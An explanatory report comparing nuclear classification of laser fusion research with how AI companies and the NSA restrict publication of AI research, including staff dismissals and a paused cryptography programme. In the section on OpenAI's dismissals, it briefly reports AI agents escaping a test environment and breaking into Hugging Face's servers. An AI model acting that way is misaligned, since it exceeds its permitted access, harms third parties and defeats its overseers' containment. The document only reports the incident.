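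In September 1971 the Soviet physicist Nikolai Basov told a conference in Hull, England, that lasers could compress fuel to very high densities. The Commission lifted its ban within months. Livermore physicists presented their calculations in Montreal in May 1972 and published them in *Nature* that September. Edward Teller called the release the first major declassification in nuclear energy in 15 years. A second reason for it, according to Kidder, was that the calculations concerned a plain droplet of fuel, which nobody thought would reveal anything about weapons.

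### Competitors in Michigan, Germany and Japan

A private company had also been working on laser fusion. Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had done secret government work, wanted to develop it commercially with a businessman named Siegel. According to Scienceline (2015), the government objected that Brueckner's idea was too similar to the hydrogen bomb and suspected him of profiting from what he had learned as a contractor. Siegel was furious because he and Brueckner thought they had invented laser fusion. John Nuckolls had been secretly working on a different version at Livermore since 1960.

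Their company, KMS Fusion of Ann Arbor, wrote its own simulation programs and reached the same forecast as Livermore, that fusion driven by a fairly small laser might release as much energy as the laser supplied. KMS told its shareholders in August 1973 that it would reach that point by the end of the year. Both groups' forecasts were badly wrong, and outside physicists could not check Livermore's reasoning until the 1972 release. By 1990 KMS was making fuel capsules for the government's programme.

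Researchers abroad had fewer restrictions. Japanese scientists published the details of their capsules for years while Americans could not discuss theirs. When DOE released its work, it acknowledged that foreign publications often duplicated earlier American results it had kept secret, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

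### Small releases, 1972 to 1990

After 1972, the government declassified the subject piece by piece. The table gives the main steps from the list posted by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Year | What the government released |
|---|---|
| 1972 | Laser compression of a uniform pellet |
| 1974 | Some designs and calculations for layered pellets, with a new guide to laser fusion |
| 1979 | The fact that some capsules use indirect drive |
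| 1983 | The fact that designers of such capsules usually consider whether the implosion is symmetrical and stable |
| 1988 | The fact that some fusion experiments used underground nuclear explosions |
| 1990 | General descriptions of the cavities used in indirect drive, and approved sketches without dimensions |
| 1993 | Most information about laboratory capsules and cavities |
| 1998 | Some results of the underground experiments |

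The 1979 release followed the *Progressive* case, though Kidder dates the release to 1980. It let scientists say that indirect drive existed, but not much about how they used it. The 1983 release shows how narrow these steps could be, since any competent physicist would already have assumed that designers cared about symmetry. Such releases mainly helped authors, who could then write ordinary sentences without sending them to headquarters, although each release also gave them another boundary to remember.

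### O'Leary's announcement

The main release came on 7 December 1993, at the press conference where Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began her Openness Initiative. She also disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of its nuclear tests secret, and released figures on plutonium production. The Department of Energy was reconsidering its rules before she arrived. Its *Classification Policy Study* (1993), which a contractor had completed in July 1992, was the first fundamental review of nuclear classification policy in more than 45 years.

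The review of fusion had taken more than three years. *Renewable Energy Groups Covet Fusion's Budget*, a set of newsletter items and clippings from Fusion Power Associates, reports that DOE's classification officials had been willing for years to relax the rules on capsules. The State Department's nonproliferation office resisted, and then one staff member at the National Security Council held up the decision for about a year. A DOE spokesperson called it the most contentious classification issue since the programme began.

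DOE said that 70 per cent of the research had been classified and that only 20 per cent still was. Stephen Dean, the president of Fusion Power Associates, called the 70 per cent figure a "gross exaggeration" and thought DOE was also overstating how much it had released. His group wanted more openness, so it had no obvious reason to play down the earlier secrecy. The new rules declassified most work on capsules and cavities below set limits on energy, size and temperature. They kept secret anything that imitated a particular weapon, most results of classified computer programs, and the data from underground explosions.

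### What secrecy had cost

Classification most clearly harmed collaboration. American researchers could not discuss capsule design with foreign scientists or with Americans who lacked the right clearance. They could often publish the results of an experiment but not the dimensions of the capsule, so readers could not repeat the experiment or fully judge it. In several cases DOE forbade its scientists to attend international conferences. Fusion Power Associates describes laboratory staff as "elated" by the release.

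Secrecy also weakened outside review of an expensive programme. In 1990 the National Research Council judged that there was a reasonable chance of igniting fuel in the laboratory and recommended work towards a new laser that might cost up to $400 million. Its judgement rested partly on the underground experiments, but it could tell the public only that these had shown "qualitatively" that the concept was sound. The council's members had seen classified evidence, and university physicists who doubted the plan could not check whether that evidence supported it.

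Nobody seems to have estimated how much money or time was lost to secrecy. American laboratories still had the most powerful fusion laser in the world, so secrecy clearly did not cripple them. But because of it, foreign groups spent effort rediscovering American results and published them first.

### The case for keeping it secret

The proliferation argument became stronger in one respect when the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union had little to learn from old American weapons research, but a less advanced country might learn a good deal. The fusion programme was also producing data and computer methods that could help a country with a basic atomic bomb develop a better one.

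Experts discussed this risk at a Harvard workshop in November 1999, recorded in the Belfer Center's *Secrecy Versus Openness*. Matthew McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that often criticised DOE's secrecy, argued that recent releases from civilian fusion and astrophysics could help proliferators. He wanted the government to give high priority to controlling fusion information that could make simple weapons more powerful. Kidder replied in effect that it was too late, because German researchers had published relevant computer programs as part of their own civilian work.

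Many participants agreed that open fusion research was a problem, but several thought that the important information was already public. None could name a case in which material from O'Leary's initiative had directly helped a country towards a bomb. This is only weak evidence that the releases were safe, because a weapons programme would not announce its sources, and six years is a short time. One participant complained that the intelligence agencies had never told DOE which information countries seeking a bomb needed most. Without that knowledge, neither side could judge well how dangerous a particular release was.

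Secrecy could also hinder nonproliferation. In the early 1970s the physicist John Holdren wrote an article warning that fusion research might spread weapons knowledge, and called for better controls. Security review delayed the article for years, and by the time it appeared, some of the information that worried him was already public.

### The 1995 National Research Council review

O'Leary asked the National Academy of Sciences for an outside opinion on DOE's rules as a whole. The result was the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), which proposed four principles:

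1. DOE should classify as little as possible, and guard narrow, clearly defined areas strictly.
2. Those who want to classify information should have to justify it.
3. DOE should classify information only if the damage from release outweighs both the public benefit and the cost of keeping the secret.
4. The public should have a say in the policy, partly through a board of outside experts.

DOE estimated that classification directly cost it nearly $100 million a year. The committee thought the indirect costs, in lost productivity and accountability, were probably several times larger. DOE thought it held about 280 million classified pages. Reviewing them by the usual methods would have taken almost 9,000 person-years, and staff were creating new classified documents faster than they released old ones.

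The committee recommended a systematic review of old Restricted Data, with priority for the documents the public most wanted, and a regulation against abuses of classification. DOE adopted such a regulation in 1997 as Part 1045. The committee also wanted to abolish Formerly Restricted Data and saw no persuasive case for Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. Because the existing incentives favoured overclassification, it suggested that DOE consider openness when it assessed the performance of its staff and contractors.

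DOE had named all the nuclear tests but had not published the explosive yields of those after 1962, because the Department of Defense had not agreed to release them. The National Research Council thought the yields would be extremely unlikely to help anyone design a weapon and would help scientists calibrate instruments for detecting foreign tests. It urged DOE to replace "blanket secrecy on such matters" with the release of useful facts, even before reviewing the documents that contained them. It named fusion as an area where DOE had already made progress.

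### The Fundamental Classification Policy Review

In February 1995 DOE began its own review of every nuclear secret it controlled, led by Albert Narath, a former director of Sandia. Seven working groups of cleared experts examined more than 50 headquarters guides, and the organisers held public meetings and invited written comments. They finished a draft by the one-year deadline, but the final report took almost another year.

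In the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), Narath's group proposed basing secrecy on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security and no other reason". It recommended releasing information on 62 topics, including some materials used at weapons plants, old military reactors, and scientific data that other countries could increasingly produce for themselves. It also recommended stricter protection for another 137 topics, including the most sensitive details of how weapons work and how the military prevents their unauthorised use.

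The group also had a practical reason to favour open science. The United States had stopped nuclear testing, so the reliability of its weapons would depend on the quality of the laboratories' scientists. Good scientists would be more willing to make a career in weapons work if colleagues elsewhere could read and recognise their research.

The National Research Council wanted officials to weigh the benefits of release against the damage, while Narath's group wanted them to consider only the risk, except for environmental, safety and health information. The group's approach is better for an author whose work is harmless but obscure, because nobody has to show that publishing it would do any good. The Council's approach is better for a paper that carries a slight risk and a large scientific benefit, as some fusion papers did. The criteria now in Part 1045 include benefits as well as harms.

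DOE had approved about 90 per cent of the proposed declassifications by January 1999, according to figures Narath gave at the Harvard workshop. The proposals that needed an act of Congress failed. The group had wanted to end the born-secret doctrine by limiting Restricted Data to information the Energy Secretary designated. It had also wanted DOE to be able to reclassify information, reasoning that officials would release more if they could correct a mistake.

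### Congress orders new checks

A separate policy for the rest of the government then complicated openness at the Department of Energy (DOE). In April 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most historical records automatically once they were 25 years old, with or without a review. The order exempted nuclear secrets, but many old files contained nuclear secrets that nobody had marked, so staff could release them without noticing. DOE warned other agencies about these unmarked secrets in a booklet.

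Some DOE officials took this concern to Congress. In 1998 Kenneth Baker of DOE wrote that some of the released files contained design information of special value to countries such as India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons that year. The government's classification watchdog disagreed about the scale of the danger, pointing out that agencies had released more than 300 million pages over 25 years, mostly without reading each page, and that there was no evidence of harm.

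Congress sided with the cautious officials. In October 1998, it passed an amendment by Senator Jon Kyl that suspended automatic declassification until the government had a plan to prevent such mistakes. From then on, reviewers had to check files page by page unless an agency certified the files as "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets.

The following year, allegations emerged that China had stolen American warhead designs from the laboratories. Senator Trent Lott introduced a second amendment, which extended the checks to hundreds of millions of pages that agencies had already released. The amendment applied to records released under Clinton's order, although Lott blamed O'Leary's initiative. One congressman repeatedly accused O'Leary of leaking a warhead design to a magazine. The magazine's picture was an artist's impression based on public sources, as Steven Aftergood of the Federation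 of American Scientists told the Belfer Center workshop.

The checks found nuclear secrets, but the rate varied widely between files. Congress provided no money for the second round, so DOE sent 47 of its reviewers to the National Archives and paid for the work with money from other declassification programmes. Aftergood reported that processing of freedom-of-information requests for classified records had almost stopped. Bryan Siebert, who ran DOE's classification office, said that laboratory scientists were publishing fewer unclassified papers and that many were unsure what they could discuss. Even Narath, who regretted the reaction, conceded that the balance might have shifted "a bit too far toward openness".

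DOE also became less open about its declassification decisions. It had published a list of them almost every year, but marked the 2002 edition "Official Use Only". That edition was the last, and DOE released it only after a freedom-of-information request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*.

The fusion releases survived. Foreign scientists already had the information, and the law did not allow DOE to reclassify it.

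### Who could change the rules

Under the system Narath's group described, an item proposed for declassification went to the Technical Evaluation Panel, DOE's main group of scientific advisers. If DOE agreed to release it, an official signed a finding under the Atomic Energy Act that publication would not cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". DOE then amended the classification guides, and reviewers at the laboratories could apply the new topics.

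The Act lets DOE declassify much Restricted Data without other agencies. The National Research Council saw this as an opportunity for the Energy Secretary to take the initiative. The long delay over fusion therefore seems to have been more political than legal. O'Leary took office while the review was under way and was willing to defend the result in public. Aftergood, writing later for the Federation of American Scientists, concluded that the choice of agency head matters more than the wording of the policy. He also noted that each group wanted different secrets released, and that fusion scientists had the advantage of asking for something specific.

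Publication by someone else was the evidence that counted most. The 1972 release followed a Soviet lecture, the 1979 release an American magazine article, and the 1993 release a series of foreign papers. Narath's group explained the pattern this way. A military plan can stay secret indefinitely because nobody else can discover it, but any skilled scientist can discover a fact of nature, so it can be kept secret only for a time. Waiting for foreign publication is a safe way to tell when a fact is no longer secret, but it guarantees that the laboratories' own scientists publish second.

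The Commission made its decision within months of Basov's lecture, but the 1993 decision took more than three years, and some results took even longer to be released. LASNEX, the program behind Livermore's 1972 forecasts, remained classified after 1993, and so did most of its output, even for capsules whose design was public. Matthew Moury, a senior Department of Energy official, eventually approved the release of that output, except where it was still classified under another topic, in a one-sentence order in the department's *Declassification Determination*.

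## Publication review inside AI companies

The fusion research stayed secret until government officials agreed to release it. An AI company that holds back a paper writes the rules itself, picks the reviewers and decides when to release the work, and it seldom has to tell outsiders that the paper exists. Most of what the public knows about the process comes from current and former staff who talked to journalists. People who are content with a review rarely do that, so these accounts may make the process look worse than it is. They are also hard to check, because as of late 2026 Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear to have published any procedure for checking research papers for dangerous content.

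### Two early cases

The best-known attempt to hold back AI work as hazardous began in February 2019, when OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a model that generates text, but released only a small version of the model. It feared that people would use the full version for spam and false news. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates from Brown University had built and released their own full-size version. OpenAI judged the danger itself, but it explained its decision publicly and kept it under review.

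Google's 2020 review of "sensitive topics" had a mainly different purpose from the laboratories' classification review. According to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, authors had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing topics such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The list of topics was not arbitrary, since face analysis can harm people. But lawyers and publicists are trained to foresee lawsuits and bad headlines, and have no special ability to tell whether a method would help someone do harm.

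### DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists there, who described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Authors often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. It is not public who those staff members were or whether any of them could make the final decision.

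DeepMind's reasons for withholding research were mostly commercial. Three former researchers said it was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. One current researcher could not imagine the company now publishing anything like the 2017 paper on transformers, the design behind today's language models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. In some such cases the worry was that publication would look "hostile", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

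DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research with the academic world, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google's other large AI group, Google Brain. The complaints came from anonymous sources, some of whom had left, and a few dozen unhappy authors would be a small share of such a large organisation. But DeepMind did not refute their main point in its reply.

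Unlike nuclear secrecy, a six-month embargo has a fixed end, but six months is a long time in AI research and far longer than the three days Los Alamos once quoted for its central review. Some DeepMind papers were never published. One source called a ban on publishing "a career killer for a researcher", and for some researchers it was the direct reason they left. Los Alamos faces the same problem when it recruits physicists.

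Publication restrictions also deprive outsiders of research they could use. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that it was hard to imagine DeepMind now releasing a project like AlphaFold, its protein structure prediction program, so readily. Her company builds AI tools for scientists and benefits from other people's openness. AlphaFold is also a doubtful example, because the reported embargo concerned generative AI, where DeepMind's main competitors are.

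### Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Later in 2025, Meta added a review that work from FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory, would have to go through before publication, according to The Information. Meta had been pushing the group to contribute to products and to spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR in 2013, was bothered enough to muse to colleagues about resigning as its chief scientist. It is not publicly known who the new reviewers are, what criteria they use or how long the review delays publication.

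Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). He also said that the company's communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. This is one critic's account, and it does not identify a paper that OpenAI stopped.

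In August 2026 OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which was responsible for anticipating catastrophic risks from its models. According to CTech, different teams now handle areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the change would bring safety and security closer to model development. It is unclear whether the team ever reviewed papers. If it did, the new arrangement resembles the system of derivative classifiers at Los Alamos, but lacks a central office that can overrule them.

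Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closer to a rule about hazardous content, though it does not cover papers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, quotes its commitment to release key information on the evaluation and deployment of Anthropic's models, "not including sensitive details". The company also promises to release information periodically on internal reports of possible non-compliance. The paper gives Anthropic 75 per cent for reporting its risks to outsiders. The promise is useful, but Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive, whereas a topic in a nuclear classification guide has to name the information it protects.

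### Company and laboratory, part by part

| Part of the system | Weapons laboratories | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The Atomic Energy Act, an executive order and the contract with DOE | The employer's own policy and its contracts with staff |
| Written criteria | Guides that DOE approves, though most authors cannot read them | No public criteria for hazards in papers; Google's 2020 list of topics was internal |
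| Reviewers' training | Tests on classification, and competence in the subject | Not public; Google's 2020 process used legal, policy and public relations staff |
| Independence from managers | A Classification Officer can overrule classifiers, but a line manager must also approve public release | No public evidence of any |
| Combined facts | Rules on association and compilation | No public rule |
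| Appeal outside the employer | To DOE | None known |
| Audit | DOE inspections, inspectors general and occasionally GAO | No known outside audit of decisions on papers |
| Later release | Declassification, sometimes after decades | Six months for DeepMind's "strategic" papers; no known route for blocked ones |

The most important difference is in authority. A laboratory has to apply the government's guides, while an AI company can quickly adopt a new reason for secrecy. The company's power is weaker in one way, because it mostly binds employees and people who have signed an agreement, so a competitor's scientist may publish the same result the next day.

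AI companies have said nothing about a rule on combined facts, but they probably need one. One team might describe a way to train a model to find software flaws, another might release a set of practice problems, and a third might publish the settings that made the training work. Each paper might pass review on its own, but a reader with all three could rebuild the tool. A reviewer who sees one paper at a time would miss this, as a derivative classifier at Los Alamos might without the Classification Office.

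### When a hazard is also an embarrassment

A company can call a paper hazardous when its real concern is money or reputation. The reports on DeepMind and Meta don't show this happening, because staff described openly commercial motives. The temptation is likely to grow, though, because protecting the public sounds like a better reason to withhold a paper than protecting sales, and outsiders who cannot see the paper cannot check whether the stated reason is true.

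A company often has both security and reputational reasons to withhold a paper. Suppose a researcher finds a short string of text that makes several companies' chatbots give instructions for a cyberattack, and the paper ranks the researcher's own employer's model as the most vulnerable. Publishing the string would help attackers, and publishing the ranking would hurt the employer. A reviewer concerned only with the hazard would remove the string and keep the ranking, at least once the companies had fixed the flaw, while one concerned only with reputation would remove the ranking and keep the string. If the company blocks the whole paper, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer was concerned about the hazard or the company's reputation.

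The weapons laboratories help authors tell security objections from commercial ones, partly by separating the two decisions. At Livermore, one office reviews software for secrets and another considers whether the laboratory would rather license it, so an author can find out which office objected. An AI company could do the same with little effort. It could still withhold a paper for commercial reasons, but it would have to give that as the reason.

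The formal ban on using secrecy to hide embarrassment about nuclear information would be harder for AI companies to copy. The ban did not help James Doyle, because the tribunal rejected his complaint before he could gather evidence of anyone's motives. A similar promise from a company would be weaker, with no outside body to investigate whether the company kept it.

### Safeguards worth borrowing

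Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University has worked out in some detail how a hazard review might run. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that without a procedure, an exception for dangerous information could become "a cover for selective opacity". Under the proposal, a committee decides on each restriction. It consists of at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study and an outside expert. They sign a form that answers five questions:

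1. Who could misuse the work, how, and on what scale?
2. How plausible is the harm, and how bad would it be?
3. Could redaction or limited sharing reduce it?
4. How much should the authors release, and to whom?
5. When, or under what condition, will the committee look again?

If an answer is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. If it does approve the restriction, a public log lists the type of material withheld, the date of the next review and the committee members' names. Anyone may challenge the decision, which sends it to a second committee with at least half its members new to the case.

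Several of these parts have counterparts at the laboratories, where they have had mixed results. Written reasons give authors something definite to dispute, but written criteria become outdated, as the fusion guides did. Navaie's form partly avoids this problem because its questions are about the danger of the particular paper. However, this makes decisions less consistent, since two committees could answer the same five questions differently.

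Appeals have helped institutions more clearly than individuals. The Kansas City Plant won its appeal against DOE's inspectors, while Doyle lost at every level. A fresh committee would improve on Doyle's appeals process, in which each official had reason to support the one below. But Navaie lets a company's internal safety team replace the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, except for stronger claims, such as that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Most research at an AI company is proprietary, so internal teams could often replace outside experts.

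The most valuable practice for AI companies to borrow from the rules on National Security Information seems to be setting a date to reconsider each decision. But in DOE's 2022 review, the people who wrote the classification guides did most of the checking, which suggests that a date does little unless someone new reconsiders the decision.

Outside audits would help most when a company has mixed motives for withholding research, because an auditor who could read the rejected papers could compare what the company cut with the reasons it gave. The laboratories' auditors seldom asked whether the classification guides were too strict, and an auditor of an AI company would need permission to ask that about the company's rules.

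### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Rules on sensitive information also govern what staff may tell outsiders in private, and safety researchers rely on such conversations to get their work checked. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the news was public by 1 October. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

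Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident that July. A group of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was its technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

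OpenAI has given no specifics about the dismissals. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear policy violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 9 October OpenAI repeated that the three had broken clear rules and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

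The researchers had set out their side the day before in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. Their accounts differ from one another:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, aloud and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says that the reason OpenAI gave was her access to an executive's email. The company had granted it for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and the IT department had not acted. She once opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
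- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says senior people knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking information to the press about Astra, one of OpenAI's models. They add that colleagues were repeating an allegation, which OpenAI had never put to them, about a board-level memo.

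Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish for privacy or legal reasons, and three people who have just lost their jobs will naturally describe their own conduct favorably. Wang's account, if complete, describes a lapse by the IT department that has little to do with safety research, which does not fit well with Balesni's explanation for all three cases. OpenAI calls its rules clear, but the researchers say the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed while they worked. A company could resolve that disagreement by publishing the rules, without discussing the individuals.

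Like the three OpenAI researchers, Doyle lost his job after a dispute over sensitive information, under guidance that his reviewers had not properly received, and his employer denied that his opinions had anything to do with it. The differences between the cases are larger. Doyle had written clearance for a published article, while the researchers rely mainly on what their managers knew and on the norms of the time. Los Alamos said it laid him off for lack of funds, whereas OpenAI alleges misconduct. Doyle could also take his case to a government tribunal and an inspector general. He did not win, but their published findings showed outsiders that the Classification Office had been badly run. The researchers appealed to bodies within the company that dismissed them. They may have claims under employment law, but no outside official is responsible for deciding whether the information was sensitive.

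OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what the information was. Aschenbrenner later said he had angered the company by sending its board a memo about poor security, and that the supposed leak contained nothing confidential.

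### The case for nuclear-style secrecy

Aschenbrenner later made the best-known argument for treating AI research like weapons research. In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the methods behind advanced AI would become the United States' most important defence secrets. He wanted companies to protect both the finished models and the "algorithmic secrets" needed to build them. Eventually, he wrote, researchers would need security clearances and would work under constant monitoring in rooms built for classified material.

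His precedent is Leo Szilard, the physicist who urged colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to stop publishing on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use their results. Niels Bohr objected that secrecy must never enter physics. Szilard won most of the argument before the government had any system of nuclear classification, so his example suits an AI company better than the later history does. Scientists voluntarily withheld results from a known enemy because of a stated danger. Unlike an AI company, however, they were not also withholding them from competitors in the same market.

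Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research. He argues that a company might lose by accepting a 10 per cent delay alone, but the country would gain if every company did. This is a reason for government rules rather than company ones, as he says. His argument also covers far more than papers. By his account, the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their advances. Stricter publication review would not stop the leaks he describes, which came through party conversation, recruitment and weak computer security.

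### Could a guide list the hazards?

Nuclear classification guides work because officials know roughly what a bomb requires and can write one topic for each part of it. Some AI hazards would easily fit this format, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), working attack code, or test questions that reveal how to make a pathogen. Aschenbrenner thinks many people may know the basic idea of a breakthrough while only dozens need its key details. DOE made the same kind of distinction about indirect drive in 1979.

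General research methods are harder to review. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that nobody was doing forbidden AI research under an international halt. It catalogues 28 possible mechanisms, including review before publication, and deliberately leaves open which research to forbid. Its examples are as broad as "general-purpose AI capabilities research". That phrase might be adequate for a treaty, but a reviewer could not apply it to a particular paper. For example, a technique that makes a model better at following instructions makes it both safer and more useful to a criminal.

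AI methods also change quickly. If officials reviewed an AI guide only every five years, the minimum frequency for DOE's guides, it would mostly describe obsolete methods. Navaie's case-by-case form looks more practical for new methods, with a short list of topics that are plainly dangerous.

### How long would a secret last?

Much AI research might pass the Smyth Report's test of what a small team could discover within a year in a college laboratory. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. It found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind them needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips can supply, an amount many universities have. A team would also need the right people, who are scarce. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance the frontier.

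Knowledge of which ideas work at scale may stay secret longer than the ideas themselves. Many ideas that look good in a small experiment fail in a large one, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale, so a rival without enormous computing resources could not easily tell which ideas were worth having. A paper reporting that an idea failed at scale could therefore be quite valuable to a competitor, though a reviewer looking for dangerous content would probably approve it.

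Aschenbrenner expects secrecy to provide a lead equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He also estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a rival making normal progress would close a tenfold gap in about two years and a hundredfold gap in about four. That lead would be useful but short by nuclear standards, since even Livermore's work on laser compression stayed secret for eight years. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, so the lead could shrink further as they take over more of the research.

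Someone who learns how to design a bomb still needs plutonium to build it. The nearest equivalent for AI is chips, and Scher argues that a durable halt would have to restrict both chips and research, because progress in one could make up for limits on the other. Without limits on chips, secrecy about algorithms therefore has to prevent more on its own than secrecy about weapons ever did.

### The cost to safety research

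Secrecy makes it harder to check whether a safety method works. Navaie looked at ten published papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. The sample is tiny, and only one person coded the papers. The papers were also public, so secrecy cannot fully explain the lack of outside checks, but a field that seldom checks its published results has little basis for relying on unpublished ones.

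Some safety work requires companies to share information. Korbak and colleagues argue that companies can't agree to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring unless their researchers can discuss how those models work. They want OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Aschenbrenner would answer that the leading country would have time to make AI safe with a lead of a year or two, but not with a lead of a month or two. Both claims may be true. But if a company kept its lead by shutting out evaluators, fewer people could identify the problems it needed to fix in the time it gained.

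Navaie suggests publishing the evidence while keeping sensitive methods confidential. Drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but keep their manufacturing methods secret. An AI company could likewise publish how it tested a safety method and what failed, and give the dangerous parts only to vetted researchers who would try to replicate the work. The arrangement depends on staff knowing exactly what they may share, and OpenAI and Korbak disagree on that point.

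## Government requests to hold back AI results

In the autumn of 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked AI companies to stop some cryptography research that they were funding themselves. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, and is separate from the NNSA, the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories. No law seems to have required the companies to agree.

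### Weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic had published similar work months earlier, in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that company researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected a system in use. Anthropic had shown the findings to the US government and industry partners before publishing them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*.

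The later findings were more serious, and the companies withheld them. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had consulted officials on "what to disclose and when" and were not publishing their methods.

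*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, a risk that publication review does not reduce.

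### What the NSA asked, proposed and published

In the first week of December, news reports described requests and proposals made to AI companies, and the NSA published advice for a different audience.

| Action | Content | Addressed to | Status on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Pause cryptography research, and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA | AI companies | Known from anonymous sources |
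| Proposal | Security clearances for sensitive work, limits on commercial users, and a first look for the NSA at significant findings | AI companies | Shared with companies; unclear whether it would be binding |
| Guidance | Move faster to post-quantum cryptography | Owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems | Public since 2 December |

The NSA's press release on the guidance acknowledges that AI companies had disclosed discoveries, but sets no limits on their research. Reuters reported the proposals in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), but could not determine whether the NSA meant them as formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them.

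The accounts also differ on which companies paused. *The New York Times* named OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters' sources added Google, saying its work had almost stopped in November. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied.

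The joint statement does not mention a pause. It defends testing models' code-breaking abilities before release, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This does not contradict the reports of a pause, because a company could keep running such tests after it stopped looking for new attacks. On 30 November, well after its reported pause began, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers judged the attack even less practical than existing ones. Either the pause did not cover that subject or Anthropic had already done the work.

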